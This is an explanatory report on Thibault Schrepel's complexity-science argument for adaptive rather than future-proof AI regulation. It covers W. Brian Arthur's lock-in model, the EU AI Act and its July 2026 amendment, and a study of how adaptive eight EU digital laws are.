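# The Amsterdam Law &amp; Technology Institute's complexity-science approach to regulating AI

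## The institute, and what Schrepel takes from W. Brian Arthur

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU Amsterdam), argues that laws on fast-moving technology should include ways to measure their effects and should change in response. He applies this argument mainly to the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. He draws on complexity science, the study of systems whose many interacting parts produce patterns that nobody could fully deduce from the parts. His chief source is W. Brian Arthur, an economist and engineer long associated with the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico.

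Schrepel belongs to the Amsterdam Law & Technology Institute (ALTI), VU Amsterdam's centre for research and training on law, the internet and technology. According to the university's *New research program Law & Technology, and new co-directors ALTI* (2023), work on the institute began around 2018 and it officially launched on 8 November 2021. Its predecessors were a Computer/Law Institute dating from 1984 and a Center for Law and Internet dating from 2010.

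The complexity approach appears to be Schrepel's own more than the institute's. He directs the university's wider research programme on law and technology, but VU Amsterdam's *Law & Technology* lists general aims, such as examining how law affects technology, and complexity is not among them. His colleagues work on other topics. One ALTI lecturer, for example, studies algorithmic discrimination and risk profiling, according to CPDP's *Vardâyani Djwalapersad*. ALTI does co-sponsor the Dynamic Competition Initiative, a research network on competition through innovation. Arthur gave a keynote at its first annual conference in April 2023 and published it as *Some Background to Complexity Economics*. Schrepel's main co-author on complexity, Nicolas Petit, is at the European University Institute in Florence.

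### From antitrust to AI rules

Schrepel came to AI from antitrust, or competition law. His earlier books deal with blockchains and with "predatory innovation", which means updating a product to hurt competitors. His largest grant is still for antitrust research. VU Amsterdam's *dr. Thibault Schrepel, LLM* lists €2 million from the European Research Council for 2026 to 2031 to design a legal regime for computational antitrust.

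Petit and Schrepel (2023) brought complexity science into this work with *Complexity-minded antitrust*. They object that competition authorities examine one market at a time, assume a stable business environment and treat competition as the sum of what individual firms do. They want authorities to look at the industry, the market and the inside of the firm together. In their example, faster internet connections, an industry-level change, led Netflix to move from DVD rental to streaming, which brought it new rivals among cable companies and film studios. They admit that one anecdote cannot support a general rule. Their more unusual proposal is that antitrust should aim to protect uncertainty as well as rivalry, because firms that cannot predict their future have to explore and innovate.

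In March 2024, Schrepel applied the argument to generative AI in *Toward A Working Theory of Ecosystems in Antitrust Law*. Authorities had begun to worry about weak competition in chips and cloud computing. Schrepel answered that the makers of AI models would respond by investing in their own infrastructure, and pointed to reports that OpenAI was trying to raise $7 trillion to do so. An authority that assumed firms would not react would misjudge the market. He drew the same lesson for legislation and called the AI Act "largely non-adaptive", a point he has also pursued in a study of eight EU laws.

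### Systems that react to themselves

In a complex adaptive system, the parts change their behaviour in response to the patterns they jointly create. Arthur's best-known illustration is El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe with Irish music on Thursdays. An evening there is pleasant when the bar is fairly empty and unpleasant when it is packed. If everyone expects a crowd, they all stay at home, and if everyone expects a quiet night, they all come, so either shared forecast proves wrong. Arthur calls such problems ill-defined, meaning that they have no single best solution because the best move depends on what other people are trying. Schrepel applies the term to lawmaking in *The evolution of economies, technologies, and other institutions* (2024).

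Attendance at the bar is an example of emergence, in which a system shows properties that its parts alone do not. In *CompLex*, their review of complexity research on law, Vivo, Katz and Ruhl (2024) acknowledge that complexity researchers have no agreed definition of a complex system. They find general agreement on some features: a large number of parts, mostly local interactions, collective behaviour that the local rules do not specify, and some randomness.

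A feedback loop is a process whose output affects how the process continues. Negative feedback reduces a change, while positive feedback amplifies it. Schrepel illustrates negative feedback with a virus that raises the body's temperature. The heat helps expel the virus, and the temperature falls again. Petit and Schrepel illustrate positive feedback with PayPal, which paid new users $10 to join in 1999. A payment service becomes more valuable as more people use it, so growth in PayPal's customer base led to further growth.

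Mainstream economics, which these authors call neoclassical, mostly studies equilibrium, a state in which nobody has a reason to act differently given the outcome that everyone's actions produce. To find it, economists commonly assume that people are alike and well informed. Most economists know these assumptions are unrealistic but keep them because they make the theory workable. Arthur drops the assumptions and asks how a state of affairs came about and whether the system ever settles. According to Schrepel, Arthur thinks it is well understood how goods and prices are allocated within an existing economy, but much less well understood how an economy and its technologies form.

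### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Arthur is best known for his model of increasing returns, in which a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. He set it out in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Four leading journals rejected the paper over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, before the *Economic Journal* published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

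Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses once and for good. Half of them, the R-adopters, have a natural preference for A. The other half, the S-adopters, prefer B. What a technology is worth to a newcomer depends on that preference and on the number of earlier adopters, nA for technology A and nB for technology B:

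| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R-adopter | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| S-adopter | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

Suppose that R-adopters start with values of 10 for A and 8 for B, that S-adopters start with 8 for A and 10 for B, and that each earlier adopter adds 0.1. The first S-adopters choose B. But suppose that after 99 arrivals 60 people have taken A and 39 have taken B. The next S-adopter gets 8 + 6.0 = 14.0 from A and 10 + 3.9 = 13.9 from B, and so takes A against their natural preference. In general, S-adopters go over to A once

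nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s

which here means a lead of more than 20. R-adopters go over to B once nB − nA > (aR − bR) / r, which is also 20. After either switch everyone chooses the leader and the lead only grows. This is lock-in, a state in which one technology's lead is so large that adopters no longer choose its rival.

Until that point, A's lead rises by one with each R-adopter and falls by one with each S-adopter, like the winnings in a coin-tossing game. By standard results on random walks, each technology has an even chance of winning with these numbers, and lock-in takes a little over 400 adopters on average. If R-adopters valued A at 12 instead of 10, B would need a lead of 40 to win them over, and A would win about two times in three. An observer could calculate these odds but still not know which technology would win, because that depends on the order in which adopters arrive.

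In the model, timing also matters to a government that wants to keep both technologies in use. When A's lead has just reached 21, a subsidy of 0.2 for each new user of B is enough to make S-adopters choose B again. A hundred adopters later, A is worth 24.0 to them and B is still worth 13.9, so the subsidy would have to exceed 10.

Arthur did not claim that all markets work this way. When returns diminish, as with hydroelectric power once the best dam sites are gone, newcomers avoid the more crowded technology, and in the long run the market divides evenly whatever order they arrive in. Two technologies can also coexist if the gains from further adoption run out. In his model, lock-in can occur even though adopters are rational and fully informed about their options when they choose. To simplify, he also assumed that adopters cannot wait, that their payoffs do not depend on later adopters,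 and that nobody owns either technology.

### The dispute over inefficient lock-in

In the example above, neither technology is better, so lock-in does no obvious harm. In another example from Arthur's 1989 article, it does. The first adopter would get 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster with use. Each newcomer chooses A because it is worth more at that moment, so B never gets the use that would have made it better than A.

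In 1995, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis criticised this example in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They accept that early events often shape later ones. The result may be as good as any other, or it may prove regrettable even though nobody could have known better at the time. They count it as a market failure only if people had a feasible way to a better outcome and failed to take it, which they think requires very restrictive assumptions. Somebody has to know that B is better yet have no way to profit from knowing it. If B has an owner, that owner can subsidise early adopters and recover the money from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis work this out for two rival business locations, using the payoffs from Arthur's example and 100 eventual firms. The landowner at the worse site could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting firms, and the landowner at the better site up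 to 2,090.

They also re-examined a favourite example of lock-in, the victory of the VHS video recorder over Sony's supposedly superior Betamax. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before VHS machines arrived in the summer of 1977. VHS could record for four hours and Betamax for two, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months. Apart from the way the tape was threaded, the main technical difference was that the VHS cassette was larger and held more tape. On this account, buyers chose a product they preferred over the early leader, which is close to the opposite of lock-in.

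Paul David, the economic historian who made the QWERTY keyboard a standard example of lock-in, replied to his critics in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000). He and Arthur use "lock-in" to mean that a system has entered a stable state, good or bad, that it will not leave without an outside shock. David argued that his critics count lock-in as serious only if everyone would gain from a change even after paying all the costs of arranging it. Such a case can hardly exist, because rational people would already have made the change. The definition also leaves out the costs of repair. A society may be right to keep a poor standard because switching would cost too much, even though a different choice at the start could have avoided that cost.

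David's reply rescues the concept but does not supply the missing cases. He says that only empirical work can show how much of economic change depends on history in this way, and the VHS story now looks like a poor example. Petit and Schrepel nevertheless list VHS and QWERTY as classic cases of lock-in, and they mention Liebowitz and Margolis only in passing, as part of a school that dismisses such effects as fables. Their argument partly avoids the problem. They grant that no test can sort inferior technologies from superior ones, and they justify intervention by the loss of uncertainty rather than efficiency. The drawback is that this would allow an authority to break up a market that had settled on the better product.

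The dispute bears more directly on Schrepel's claim that Arthur's work gives the law a role in unfreezing markets "stuck in inferior outcomes". The fewer such markets there are, the smaller that role is. Arthur's theory does not settle the matter, since both sides relied on it in the American antitrust case against Microsoft. The company used it to argue that increasing returns benefit consumers, and the government used it to argue that they trap consumers.

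### New technologies from old ones, and simulated markets

Arthur's later work is about where technologies come from. Darwin's mechanism, small variations followed by selection, explains how an existing design improves, but Arthur thought it could not explain radically new technologies such as radar or the jet engine. He studied about 20 technologies over 12 years and concluded in his 2009 book *The Nature of Technology* that inventors solve problems by combining existing technologies. Each invention can then become part of later ones. He calls this process combinatorial evolution.

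Equations are a poor tool for following such processes, so Arthur turned to agent-based models, computer simulations in which many different actors follow their own rules and learn from results. He built an artificial stock market with the computer scientist John Holland and others. They started from a 1978 model by the economist Robert Lucas in which all investors are alike, and replaced those investors with small programs that differed from one another. Each program tested several hypotheses about the market and kept only those that worked. The simulated market produced bubbles and crashes, which Lucas's version did not. In a later paper, *All Systems Will Be Gamed*, Arthur used the same method to study how people exploit the weak points of a policy.

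Schrepel proposes that legislators use such models before they regulate. They could simulate how different groups, such as people who care most about privacy and people who care most about quality, respond to a data protection rule. They could also test in what order to introduce several laws, and run a model many times to see how hard a market is to change. He reasons that if the runs end differently, the market is fragile and a modest rule may change it, but if they all end alike, only a major intervention will. This fits Arthur's adoption model, where a small push matters early and hardly at all after lock-in. But while varying results show that a small push could change the outcome, they don't show that the change would be the one the legislator wants. They may also reflect the model's assumptions more than the market. Schrepel offers these uses as possibilities and reports no trial of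 them on an actual law.

### What Schrepel infers for law

Arthur gives limited policy advice, mostly about choosing between technologies. He warned in 1983 that when a government uses subsidies to keep two increasing-returns technologies in balance, small subsidies achieve nothing and large ones tip the market the other way. He also holds that a planner cannot know in advance which technology will turn out best. He regards institutions as a kind of social technology that evolves with the economy, but the conclusions about how to write laws are Schrepel's.

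The most important of them starts from Arthur's point that people react to the patterns around them. A law is part of those patterns, so firms will react to it too. Schrepel writes in *Complexity Science for Antitrust Lawyers* that they will "interpret the rules, play with the rules, and eventually bend the rules." A rule written as the final answer to a fixed problem will therefore become outdated as firms respond to it. Schrepel wants the law to change in light of how firms respond. His example is a speed limit that officials reset every month according to whether it has reduced crashes. Legislators would still set the first version of a rule, but adaptation would let them reverse it if it proved wrong. The speed limit is a favourable example, because crashes are easy to count and everyone agrees that fewer are better. Many of the harms AI laws address are harder to measure.

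Vivo and colleagues also describe law as a complex system full of feedback, in which the people and companies subject to rules try to influence how those rules are made and interpreted. But their aim is to measure and model legal systems. Concluding that laws should revise themselves requires a further argument, and Schrepel supplies part of it in his case against future-proof rules.

Schrepel infers from combinatorial evolution that a rule on one component affects everything built on it. Blockchain records, for instance, are designed to be unalterable, and a law restricting this feature would affect every application that relies on it, including harmless ones. He says the same of encryption. He therefore prefers to regulate uses, or the people and companies involved, rather than technical features. This is sensible, but only as a presumption, because repairing a defective component can protect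 everything built on it. Schrepel leaves some room for this by also suggesting that authorities watch technologies on which many others depend and, where necessary, require their owners to license them on fair terms.

Schrepel goes furthest beyond Arthur on innovation in general. Arthur writes that technology, more than science or law, created the modern world. Schrepel concludes that regulation should above all protect the conditions in which new technologies emerge, and that legislators should regularly look for and remove rules that hinder innovation. He accepts that some technologies do only harm and may deserve a ban. But legislators usually have to decide whether a particular rule on a particular technology does more good than harm, and the past benefits of technology as a whole are little help in deciding that.

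EU law already has several ways to change a rule after its adoption, and the AI Act uses them. The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places detailed duties on high-risk systems, including many of those employers use to select job applicants. It requires disclosure for chatbots and artificially generated images, and leaves most other systems largely alone. Separate duties apply to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can serve many different tasks. Parliament and the Council, the EU's two legislative chambers, can amend any of this, but slowly. For smaller changes, they may let the European Commission adopt delegated acts, which supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law and which either chamber can block. The Commission can use a delegated act to add or remove entries on the list of high-risk uses, but not to abolish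 the duties that apply to listed uses. Implementing acts set uniform conditions for applying a law, under the supervision of committees of member-state officials. A review clause requires or allows an evaluation of the law at set times. Under the AI Act, the Commission must reconsider the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year and evaluate the whole Act every four years.

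## Why Schrepel thinks AI rules cannot be future-proof

The drafters of the AI Act provided for later changes but tried to word the law so that it would need few. They did not tie it to a particular technique, such as deep neural networks, and they defined AI broadly enough to cover methods not yet invented. In *Adaptive Regulation*, Schrepel (2026) argues that this approach cannot work for a technology that changes as AI does.

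### Two kinds of rule

A future-proof rule is worded so broadly that it stays valid without revision as technology changes. An adaptive rule, which Schrepel also calls "future-responsive", includes ways for officials to observe its effects and revise it in response.

A speed limit that officials reset each month in light of crashes is an adaptive rule. A future-proof version might tell drivers to travel at a safe speed. It would never need rewriting and would cover vehicles that do not exist yet, but drivers and courts would have to work out what it requires. Schrepel argues that future-proof rules in general give up precision and may become outdated anyway. Frequent change alone does not make a rule adaptive, however, because officials who changed the limit every month in response to motorists' complaints would still not know what effect the old limit had.

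Schrepel's argument applies to only some of what "future-proof" can mean. He cites two legal scholars, Ranchordás and Van 't Schip, who define future-proof regulation as "resilient to novel events". A law with good revision procedures could meet that definition. The European Commission also uses the word for REFIT, its programme for evaluating and improving existing laws.

His argument against future-proof AI rules has four steps:

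1. AI and the markets around it are complex adaptive systems.
2. Nobody can foresee how they will develop.
3. Broad wording cannot make up for this lack of foresight.
4. Rules that officials revise in response to measured effects do better.

### Is AI a complex adaptive system?

Schrepel's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025) points to language models that gain unexpected abilities as developers make them larger, and to systems that find strategies their creators never thought of. Both are examples of emergence. A complex adaptive system also needs parts that react to the patterns they create, as AI companies, their customers and their investors clearly do. A single trained model fits this definition less well because its internal settings usually stay fixed while people use it. Large groups of AI agents that respond to one another fit better. Schrepel's argument probably only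 needs the market to be a complex adaptive system, since the law addresses people and companies.

This description fits almost any market. Schrepel accepts that future-proof rules worked adequately in the industrial economy of the twentieth century, where firms and customers also reacted to one another. Complexity alone therefore cannot explain why AI needs a different kind of rule, and much of the explanation must be the speed of technological change.

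*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument that does not depend on a theory of complex systems. It recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies, mainly because regulators know little about these technologies at first and the technologies keep changing.

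### How far AI progress can be foreseen

Schrepel holds that nobody can predict emergent properties from a system's starting conditions. Some aspects of AI progress have nevertheless followed a fairly regular trend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

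Forecasters have still done badly. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed that figure by July, by Todd's count. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, and they had reached 94% by September.

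Most of these errors were about speed, and most were in the same direction. Company leaders' predictions were closer, though slightly too optimistic. This supports a weaker conclusion than Schrepel's claim that prediction is impossible in principle, since a legislator who had taken the optimists seriously would have been roughly right about the pace.

But legislators also need to know what people will do with AI and whom it will harm, and time horizons on software tasks are little help in predicting either. Schrepel's argument from unpredictability is stronger here. Even if AI progress is predictable, its speed supports his view that rules cannot be future-proof. Four years of growth at METR's rate would multiply time horizons about ten-thousandfold. The trend may not last that long, but even a fraction of that growth would make the AI Act's four-year interval between full evaluations look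 too long.

### ChatGPT and the limits of broad wording

Schrepel uses the history of the AI Act to argue that regulators and courts cannot always deal with surprises by interpreting a law's broad wording. The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by purpose, such as health care, education or policing, and attached stricter duties to the riskier purposes. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose underlying model had no single purpose. It could suggest a medical diagnosis, a high-risk use, or write a story, a low-risk one.

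Parliament responded by adding a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. The Act presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that only a few leading developers can tell with confidence whether a model exceeds this threshold.

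The new chapter is closer to an extension of the Act's architecture than to the replacement Schrepel describes, since the final Act still classifies systems by use and adds duties for the models underneath. The draft failed because of a fairly specific assumption, that each system has an intended purpose which determines its risk, and not because of how broadly it defined AI. The episode shows that broad terms cannot make up for categories that no longer match the technology, but it does not show that broad terms are useless. The development was also at least partly foreseeable, because OpenAI had released GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose language model, in 2020.

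The episode also fits poorly with Schrepel's earlier preference for regulating uses over technical features. The 2021 draft regulated uses, and by his own account it failed for that reason. The remedy relied on a technical feature, the amount of computation used in training. He could reconcile the two positions, because he had also suggested that authorities watch technologies on which many others depend, and a general-purpose model is one of these. But then his preference for regulating uses would not apply in one of the most important cases in AI.

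A numerical threshold is more exact than a description of uses, but it can go out of date faster, for example if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. Laws that regulate technical features therefore need quicker revision. For this reason, the AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act.

### Do rules that follow measured effects do better?

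Even if broad wording fails, adaptive rules may fail too. Schrepel's study of eight EU laws records which adaptive features they contain, but it does not test whether laws with more of these features produce better results.

His own speed-limit example shows one difficulty. Suppose that a road has about 40 crashes a month and that a lower limit would prevent one in ten. If crashes happen independently of one another, chance alone typically moves the monthly count up or down by about six, the square root of 40. That is more than the four crashes the new limit prevents. Over *n* months the limit prevents 4*n* crashes, while the typical chance difference between two periods of that length is √(76*n*). For the effect to be twice as large as this chance difference, officials would need

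4*n* > 2√(76*n*), or *n* > 19

They would have to keep each limit for more than a year and a half. If they reset it every month, they would mostly be reacting to noise. AI rules have the same problem when harms are infrequent or a rule's effect is modest. Legislators then face a dilemma, because reliable measurement takes time and AI keeps changing in the meantime.

Schrepel concedes that complexity science can explain how a feedback loop concentrates a market but cannot determine whether a concentrated market is acceptable. He leaves such judgements to democratic politics. Even setting the speed limit requires such a judgement, since somebody must decide how much travel time a prevented crash is worth. He also accepts that constantly changing rules would disrupt business planning and discourage innovation, so he tries to make the process of change predictable.

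He then argues that these limits make complexity science worthwhile, because it takes uncertainty as its starting point. That uncertainty is a reason to expect mistakes and make them easier to correct, but it is not evidence that officials will correct them well. For extreme risks, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends working through possible scenarios before any harm appears, since revising a rule in response to measured harm may be too late.

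### The amendment of July 2026

Schrepel argues that legislators could repair the AI Act after ChatGPT only because they had not yet adopted it. If they had adopted it before November 2022, he writes, its architecture "would have ossified". In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, he says that full legislative changes take years.

A recent amendment to the Act provides a partial test of this claim. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), using the ordinary legislative procedure, in which both must agree on the text. The Commission had proposed the change on 19 November 2025, and the two institutions signed the final version on 8 July, less than eight months later, whereas the original Act took more than three years. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026),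 the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for many high-risk systems would have begun to apply.

The main changes, with the legislators' stated reasons, include these:

| Subject | Before | After | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 | Late technical standards and national authorities |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 | Late technical standards and national authorities |
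| Staff knowledge of AI | Firms must ensure it | Firms must take measures to support it | Burden, particularly on smaller firms |
| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban on AI that produces them | Ban from 2 December 2026, with conditions | Widespread use of such systems since 2024 |
| "Safety component", a term that helps decide which products count as high-risk | Wider, less clear definition | Excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people | Old definition risked covering too much |

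Legislators rewrote a definition in the adopted AI Act and added two bans, so the Act can evidently change quickly, and in more than its technical details. Schrepel's claim that it would have ossified is therefore too strong, though a larger repair might well have taken longer. A deadline gave the legislators an unusual reason to hurry, and they did not rebuild the Act's basic structure, as they would have had to if ChatGPT had arrived after adoption.

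The amendment also provides some evidence on whether broad wording lasts. Schrepel warned in 2025 that a definition of AI that looked broad then might be irrelevant by 2027. When legislators amended the Act, they did not change its definition of an AI system. He had also argued that no wording could have anticipated AI agents. The legislators placed agents in a catch-all category for "other emerging AI technologies", in a new list that specifies which kinds of AI each assessment body may check. The Commission can update the list by delegated act, so the list combines broad wording with a means of revision.

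### Measured effects or political pressure?

By Schrepel's definition, the speed of the amendment matters less than whether it responded to the Act's effects. In the recitals, the opening paragraphs that give reasons for an EU law, Parliament and the Council refer to experience with the parts of the Act already in force and report that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. These observations concern preparation. Most duties for high-risk systems had not yet begun, so nobody could have measured whether they reduced harm.

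The change to the staff training duty comes closest to Schrepel's model. The duty had applied since February 2025, and the recitals cite experience from stakeholders and data on the burden it created, but they give no figures and do not cover whether staff had learned more about AI. The recitals also mention the Act's requirement to keep its list of banned practices under review, but the new bans responded more to observed misuse of AI than to the measured effect of an existing rule.

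The proposal had political aims from the start. The European Commission opened its explanation of it with a commitment to strengthen competitiveness and lighten regulatory burdens. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, the Commission maintained that the changes were technical and needed no impact assessment. AK Europa rejects that view. In *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC likewise complains that the proposal lacked clear evidence and went well beyond a targeted modification. Both groups opposed weakening the Act, so their criticism is not neutral.

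Raposo criticises the amendment for nearly the opposite reason. She thinks the Act overregulates. She welcomes the ban on intimate imagery because it closes a real gap, but considers most of the other changes cosmetic. The evidence suggests that the postponements resulted from missing preparations and pressure to reduce burdens, while the bans were a response to visible abuse. Systematic measurement of the Act's effects played little part.

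### Draghi's pause and Schrepel's reply

Schrepel had written about postponement before the amendment passed, in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, published in The Regulatory Review in November 2025. He was replying to Mario Draghi, the Italian economist and former prime minister, who had called for a pause on the Act because he worried that the EU was moving too fast without understanding the drawbacks. Schrepel shared this worry but argued that "a pause that merely delays rigid rules is no solution". He wanted the EU to collect data on the Act's outcomes and set thresholds that would trigger revision, such as a number of reported incidents or a level of compliance costs for small companies.

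Schrepel does not appear to have commented publicly on the July amendment, but his reply to Draghi gives a standard for judging it. The legislators paused the Act and also introduced new bans, but they left its review clause unchanged and added no thresholds of the kind he proposed.

In one respect, the amendment moved away from Schrepel's approach. The original Act required the Commission to set a common template for providers' plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template to give providers more flexibility. If providers monitor their systems in different ways, regulators will find it harder to compare the results. The amendment also moved slightly towards his approach by giving authorities that protect fundamental rights access to machine-readable information.

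The legislators also gave member states until August 2027, instead of August 2026, to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under official supervision. This postpones a possible source of evidence. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, the Act requires reports on the sandboxes to include lessons and, where relevant, recommendations for revising the Act.

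## How adaptive the AI Act and seven other EU laws are

Schrepel bases his claim that the EU's digital laws respond poorly to their own effects on a study of eight of them, in which he searched each law for adaptive features. He circulated the study as a working paper in 2025 and published it in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* in 2026 as *Adaptive Regulation*.

### Eight laws and fourteen criteria

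The AI Act is one of the eight, which Schrepel calls the EU Digital Acts. The others are:

- the Data Governance Act, on reusing public-sector data and sharing data voluntarily
- the Digital Markets Act, on the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers"
- the Digital Services Act, on content moderation
- the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), on the IT security of financial firms
- the Chips Act, on the supply of semiconductors
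- the Data Act, on access to data and its use
- the Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of digital products

Schrepel chose the eight laws because they form the core of the EU's digital rules, pursue different aims and date from the same three years, 2022 to 2024, which makes them easier to compare. He describes them as all the laws on the digital economy that the EU adopted then, but the EU also adopted laws on crypto-assets in 2023 and on digital identity in 2024.

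He asked 14 questions about each law, grouped by the stages through which a law would adapt:

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Must regulators collect data on the law's effects? Must companies supply data in real time? Must the data be machine-readable? |
| Triggers | Does the law define indicators for when to revise it? Does it set review dates? Are reviews mandatory? |
| Adaptation | What procedure changes the law? What can the Commission change by itself? Which parts can change? Can rules become both stricter and looser? |
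| Institutional learning | Does some body have the task of proposing changes? Who can start a revision? Must officials consult affected groups? Must they assess the impact of a change first? |

Schrepel recognises that more of each feature is not always better. Regulators who consult companies learn how a rule works in practice, but they also give the companies a chance to capture the process. Changing a core definition may keep a law relevant, but it can have unintended effects throughout the law.

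### Results across the eight laws

*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel's short article on the study, reports that about 75% of the laws, or six of the eight, require some collection of data on their effects. The clearest exception is the Data Governance Act. Schrepel counts generously, because several of the duties he includes concern compliance more than effects. The Digital Markets Act, for example, requires the Commission to monitor whether gatekeepers meet their obligations, which it could do without learning whether competition had improved.

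Only the Digital Services Act has anything like real-time monitoring. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to open their data to regulators through interfaces that software can query, but regulators have to ask for the data, so this is not a continuous feed. It also requires platforms to send their decisions to restrict users' content to a machine-readable database.

Nearly all the laws have fixed review dates, usually three to five years apart. The Data Act requires a single review by 2028, and the first review of the Cyber Resilience Act is not due until 2030. Only two laws, the Chips Act and the AI Act, define indicators of their performance. The Chips Act's indicators include private co-investment and the venture capital that small firms raise, and the body that runs its programme must report on them every year. But no one is required to revise the law when an indicator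 reaches a certain level.

Schrepel also found that under all eight laws only the Commission can start a revision. National authorities and expert bodies can advise it, but he considers its monopoly a "single point of failure".

All eight laws would have failed this test however they were written. The EU treaties give the Commission an almost exclusive right to propose legislation, and only the Commission can adopt delegated acts. Parliament and the Council can ask it for a proposal but cannot normally make one themselves, and the drafters of a single law could not have given a national agency the right to propose legislation.

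Drafters can let others ask for a review and require the Commission to answer, as Article 41 of the Digital Markets Act does. Three or more member states can ask the Commission to investigate whether the law should cover a new type of service, or whether it fails to deal with some unfair practice. They must supply evidence, and the Commission has four months to decide whether there are grounds to investigate. An investigation can lead to a delegated act or a proposal to amend the law. Although the Commission can refuse a request, Article 41 is a counterexample to Schrepel's claims that member states can at most object to certain implementing acts and that none of the laws gives national authorities a channel for such requests.

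### How the AI Act monitors its effects

Schrepel points to three annual reports as sources of data under the AI Act. They cover police use of real-time biometric identification, the work of regulatory sandboxes, and the activities of the Advisory Forum, a body of outside experts and interest groups. None of these reports would show whether the Act makes high-risk systems safer.

The Act has better potential sources of information, because providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. But the July 2026 amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so this information will come late.

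Schrepel groups the AI Act with laws under which companies report critical incidents within 24 to 72 hours. Article 73 of the Act normally allows 15 days, but only ten after a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act therefore usually gives companies longer than he says, which strengthens his complaint.

### Reviews, due and done

The AI Act has more scheduled reviews than most of the other laws. The European Commission's *Article 112*, an online copy of the Act's review clause, gives these dates:

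| Subject of review | First due | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | Within a year of August 2024 | Every year |
| Areas covered by the high-risk list, transparency duties, and supervision | August 2028 | Every four years |
| Powers and resources of the AI Office | August 2028 | No |
| Standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models | August 2028 | Every four years |
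| Voluntary codes of conduct | August 2028 | Every three years |
| The whole Act | August 2029 | Every four years |
| Enforcement | August 2031 | No |

The annual review will last only as long as the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts under the Act. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

General-purpose AI models surprised the Act's drafters, yet the chapter on them has no review of its own before the general evaluation in 2029, apart from the review of energy standards. Schrepel does not mention this gap in the schedule.

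Only the annual review has come due so far, and it started late. The European Commission's *Rapport adopté en application de l'article 112, paragraphe 1* (2026) reached the Council on 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force. The Commission describes it as the first report under Article 112(1), so there was none in the Act's first year. The Portuguese government announced its publication on 5 June in *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026).

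The July 2026 amendment was far advanced by then. The Commission had proposed it six months before the report reached the Council, so the report cannot have prompted it. Schrepel praises the Act's mandatory yearly review, among other features, but in this case the larger revision was proposed first.

Schrepel credits the Act with clear measures of inputs, processes and outcomes. The reports due from August 2028 must pay attention to the resources of national authorities, the fines they impose, the state of technical standards, and the number of firms entering the market, including small ones. The number of new firms is an outcome of a kind, but none of the four is a measure of harm to the people the Act is supposed to protect. The clause also sets no thresholds. The AI Office must also develop a method for assessing risk levels to guide changes to the lists.

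### Who learns from experience

Schrepel considers the AI Act exceptional among the eight laws for its learning institutions. The AI Office oversees general-purpose models, the AI Board brings together representatives of the member states, and the Advisory Forum gives written opinions. The Board can issue recommendations on whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need amending, which Schrepel describes as a power to propose amendments. The Commission must take the Board's findings into account in its reviews but does not have to follow them.

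The AI Office, one of the three institutions that should help the Commission learn, is less independent than this list suggests. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* that it is part of the Commission and has no legal autonomy.

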